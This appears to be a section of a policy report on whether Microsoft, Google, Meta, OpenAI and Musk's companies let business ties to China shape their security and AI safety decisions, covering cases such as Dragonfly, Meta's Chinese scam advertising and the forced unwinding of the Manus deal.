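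No public evidence shows that an engineer misused the access. But ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the Pentagon described escorted access without mentioning China, so officials had little chance of detecting the practice and objecting to it. Because Microsoft could end the practice within days, it was probably a way to save money and find skilled staff more easily rather than a technical necessity. Chinese sales do not explain it well, because Microsoft could have kept selling software in China while employing engineers elsewhere.

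In this case, a staffing tie weakened a security arrangement for cloud systems, not for AI models. Microsoft's known decisions about AI in China were more cautious. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had barred its Beijing research laboratory from work on facial recognition and quantum computing. In August 2025, after Chinese hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese security firms sample attack code for flaws it had not yet patched. There is no public evidence that exposure to China led Microsoft to weaken an AI safeguard.

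### Google's withdrawal and Dragonfly

Google left the Chinese search market in 2010 and later tried to return. It had opened a censored search engine there in 2006. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It announced that it would stop censoring results, and in March it redirected Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

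No American law required this. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, reportedly argued strongly for it. A company executive described Google's existing Chinese revenue as immaterial, but the company gave up most of its prospects in what was already the world's largest internet market. It continued to sell advertising to Chinese companies that wanted customers abroad.

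Google later sought to return to China because of those prospects. In 2017 it secretly began to develop Dragonfly, a search app that would meet Chinese censorship rules. Ryan Gallagher exposed the project in August 2018 in The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal*. The app would have removed banned websites and returned nothing for certain searches about human rights, democracy and protest. A prototype also linked searches to phone numbers, which could have helped the police identify users.

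About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Chief executive Sundar Pichai defended the project that October, saying the app could answer more than 99% of queries. Google's privacy staff then objected that the team was using searches from 265.com, a Chinese website Google owned, to work out what it would have to censor, and the team lost access to that data. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended the project.

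Staff and journalists did more than any formal promise to stop Dragonfly, but the lack of Chinese approval may also have contributed. Google had not received that approval and might never have obtained it while the trade dispute continued. The episode is still a warning about voluntary withdrawals, because Google's managers in 2017 did not feel bound by the 2010 decision to withdraw, and most employees learned of the change from the press.

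Dragonfly was mainly a censorship and privacy issue, with a weaker link to AI security. In June 2018, while Dragonfly was still secret, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees had protested against the contract, which explains the decision without any Chinese influence, although ending the contract while pursuing Dragonfly looks inconsistent. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American military officer, later complained that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military.

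Google's removal of its weapons pledge in February 2025 is also hard to attribute to China, because the change made it easier for Google to work for the American military, which Beijing had no reason to want. No public evidence shows that Google's business in China changed any of its AI safety or security decisions.

### Meta's Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people in other countries. Internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained show what happened when protecting users would have reduced Meta's income from these ads. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the Reuters articles about the documents.

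Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue in 2024, or more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, managers asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and again let new Chinese agencies sell advertising on its platforms. By mid-2025, the share of revenue from banned content had risen to about 16%.

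A fall from 19% to 9% of $18 billion in revenue would cost Meta up to $1.8 billion a year, about 1.1% of its total revenue. The loss would be smaller if lawful advertisers bought the space. According to another document, from February 2025, staff who vetted suspect advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta said the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. It also said the China team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

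According to the documents, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertising worldwide and regarded them as certain. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. In the test of self-interest, p was therefore 1 and L was at most $1 billion, so the expected penalty was well below the revenue. A document from November 2024 makes the same comparison and records that managers decided to act only when regulators were about to. Meta denied that this was its policy.

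This is the best evidence that Chinese revenue influenced a safety decision at any company in the table. But the decision concerned fraud, and Meta disputes the explanation. The evidence does not show that Meta would weaken the security of its AI models for the same reason.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI starting in 2015, when it hoped to bring Facebook to China. Meta called her testimony false. Even if she is right, the briefings took place years before Meta made any of its current AI pledges.

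### Beijing's order to undo the Manus purchase

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. Meta said that Manus would have no Chinese owners after the sale and would stop operating in China. This was a clean separation from an American security perspective, but the Chinese government considered the separation itself a threat.

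Chinese officials began an investigation in January 2026 and barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, from leaving the country. On April 27 they ordered the companies to cancel the $2 billion deal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that the officials relied on investment rules from 2020 and treated the earlier move of staff, data and technology to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese supervision. It was the first time China had publicly used these rules to block an investment in AI.

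Meta had to give up control of Manus, recover its money and destroy the data and technology it had acquired. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported on June 11 that Meta had set up a barrier between the two companies' data and told its staff to phase Manus out, while the founders sought $1 billion towards buying the company back. A day later, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) described the operational and data ties as fully severed. On August 12 Manus announced its return to independence, which *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (China Daily, 2026) called a "rare unwinding". According to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026), Manus planned to delete some users' data on August 24.

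Meta thus complied within four months, although Manus was in Singapore and China already blocked Meta's platforms. It may have wanted to protect its advertising income from China, since losing 11% of one year's Chinese revenue would have equalled the price of Manus. It may also have complied because it could not easily run a company whose chief executive, Xiao, was unable to leave China. Meta has not said which reason mattered more.

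The order changed what Meta could own, but there is no evidence that it changed an AI safety or security decision. The order may also have created a security problem. The commission's staff point out that Manus's engineers may have absorbed technical knowledge from Meta during the months they worked together.

### OpenAI's block and the route through Microsoft

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China. Developers there could reach its models through its programming interface, often with software that disguised their location, until OpenAI began blocking this traffic in July 2024. The block probably cost OpenAI little lawful revenue, because China's internet filters already stopped most people from using ChatGPT and OpenAI would have needed Chinese approval to offer it to the public.

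OpenAI's block also left customers in China a lawful alternative. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and in 2024 it said eligible customers in China could continue to use them from data centres outside the country. It later limited this service in China to businesses. OpenAI reportedly received part of Azure's revenue from these models, so it could still earn money from customers it refused to serve itself. Neither company has published figures for this revenue.

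OpenAI's restriction depended on where the customer was, unlike Anthropic's, which depended on who owned it. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore be eligible to buy from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. OpenAI may have wanted those sales, or it may have doubted that ownership checks would work.

No public evidence shows that Chinese revenue changed an OpenAI safety or security decision. American officials have had a more visible effect on such decisions. According to Gioino, senators wrote in August 2026 that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

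### Elon Musk's divided interests

Elon Musk's AI developer leaves China out of its plans, but his carmaker, Tesla, depends on China. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, 93% of it in AI, and that the estimate excludes China and Russia.

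This exclusion is weak evidence of a sacrifice. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has no licence in China, and Musk told the Financial Times in October 2022 that Beijing had sought assurances that he would not sell it there. An estimate of future markets also does not rule out current Chinese income. SpaceX owns the social network X, which sold advertising to Chinese companies when it was called Twitter.

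The prospectus is also incomplete about the AI business in other ways. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a shareholder group's complaint that the filing did not mention the departure of most of xAI's co-founders. Chinese investment in SpaceX also came to light outside the prospectus. ProPublica reported in 2025 that an insider had testified in a Delaware court case that some Chinese investors had bought stakes directly. Such shareholders could learn confidential information if the company shares it with investors.

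Tesla's exposure is much larger, and its Shanghai factory builds about half of its cars. edgar.tools' *Income Taxes* shows that in 2025 Tesla paid China $751 million, or 61% of its $1.2 billion in cash income taxes. This suggests the Chinese business is very profitable, though the figure exaggerates the difference from the United States, where tax credits and past losses reduce what Tesla pays.

Tesla does not disclose the value of its Chinese property. Its accounts list the United States and Germany separately and group all other countries together at $4.6 billion, so the Chinese assets have a book value of at most $4.6 billion, about 10% of the total. A seizure would cost Tesla much more than the assets' book value, because the company would also lose their production.

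Chinese pressure on Tesla could affect Musk's decisions about SpaceX, even though the two companies have different shareholders and SpaceX's decisions should not depend on Tesla's interests. In an example with invented numbers, Musk owns 40% of SpaceX and 15% of Tesla, and SpaceX is considering a security measure worth $1 billion to the company. His share of the benefit would be $400 million, but if China responded with action that cost Tesla $3 billion, his share of the loss would be $450 million. He would be better off without the measure, while SpaceX's other shareholders would want it. SpaceX tells investors that Musk can control the outcome of shareholder votes, so the others could not easily overrule him.

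Brazil has already pressured one of Musk's companies over the conduct of another. In 2024 its Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets during a dispute with X, then a separate business, and the government eventually took $3.3 million from the two. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* notes that SpaceX warns investors of similar seizures. China's Decree 835 might allow something comparable if officials treated Tesla as SpaceX's affiliate, but that interpretation is speculative.

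Musk also has strong reasons to satisfy Washington. The US government provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue and could damage the company by cancelling contracts. In February 2024 Representative Mike Gallagher alleged that SpaceX might be withholding its military satellite service from American forces in Taiwan, which would have suited Beijing. SpaceX said it was complying with all its government contracts. The allegation remains unproved, and it concerned satellites, not AI. There is no public evidence that Tesla's dependence on China has changed a safety or security decision at xAI.

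### The case for continued trade

Trade with a rival state may also have security benefits. Brad Smith defended Microsoft's presence in China to the House committee in 2024 partly by arguing that it helped the company learn from what was happening elsewhere. This argument has some historical support, since American engineers who had worked with German partners could tell wartime investigators where Germany made its precision bearings.

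The benefit depends on the type of tie. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory gave the company early access to excellent research, including the 2015 work on residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper AI models. But many of the laboratory's former researchers later led Chinese technology companies, so those companies gained knowledge too. Meta's advertising sales to Chinese exporters bring in far more money, but Meta learns much less about Chinese AI from them.

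Supporters of trade also argue that it makes governments more careful, because both sides have something to lose. In the truce of November 2025, for example, each government withdrew measures that were hurting the other. The truce also worries critics, because one of the withdrawn measures was an American security rule. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade encourages peace when governments expect it to continue, but can make conflict more likely when they expect to lose it. Expectations for trade in AI are now poor. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both the American government and American developers acting against methods that Chinese companies had long relied on.

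Commercial contacts might also help to spread safety standards. After visiting China in 2023, Musk said he had warned senior officials that a superintelligent AI could take control from them. His factory may have helped him get the meetings. He also said that China would regulate the technology. China issued rules for generative AI that July, but it had published a draft in April, before his trip, so he probably did not cause them. Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments is better evidence that companies from both countries can accept common standards, and it did not depend on American companies selling AI in China.
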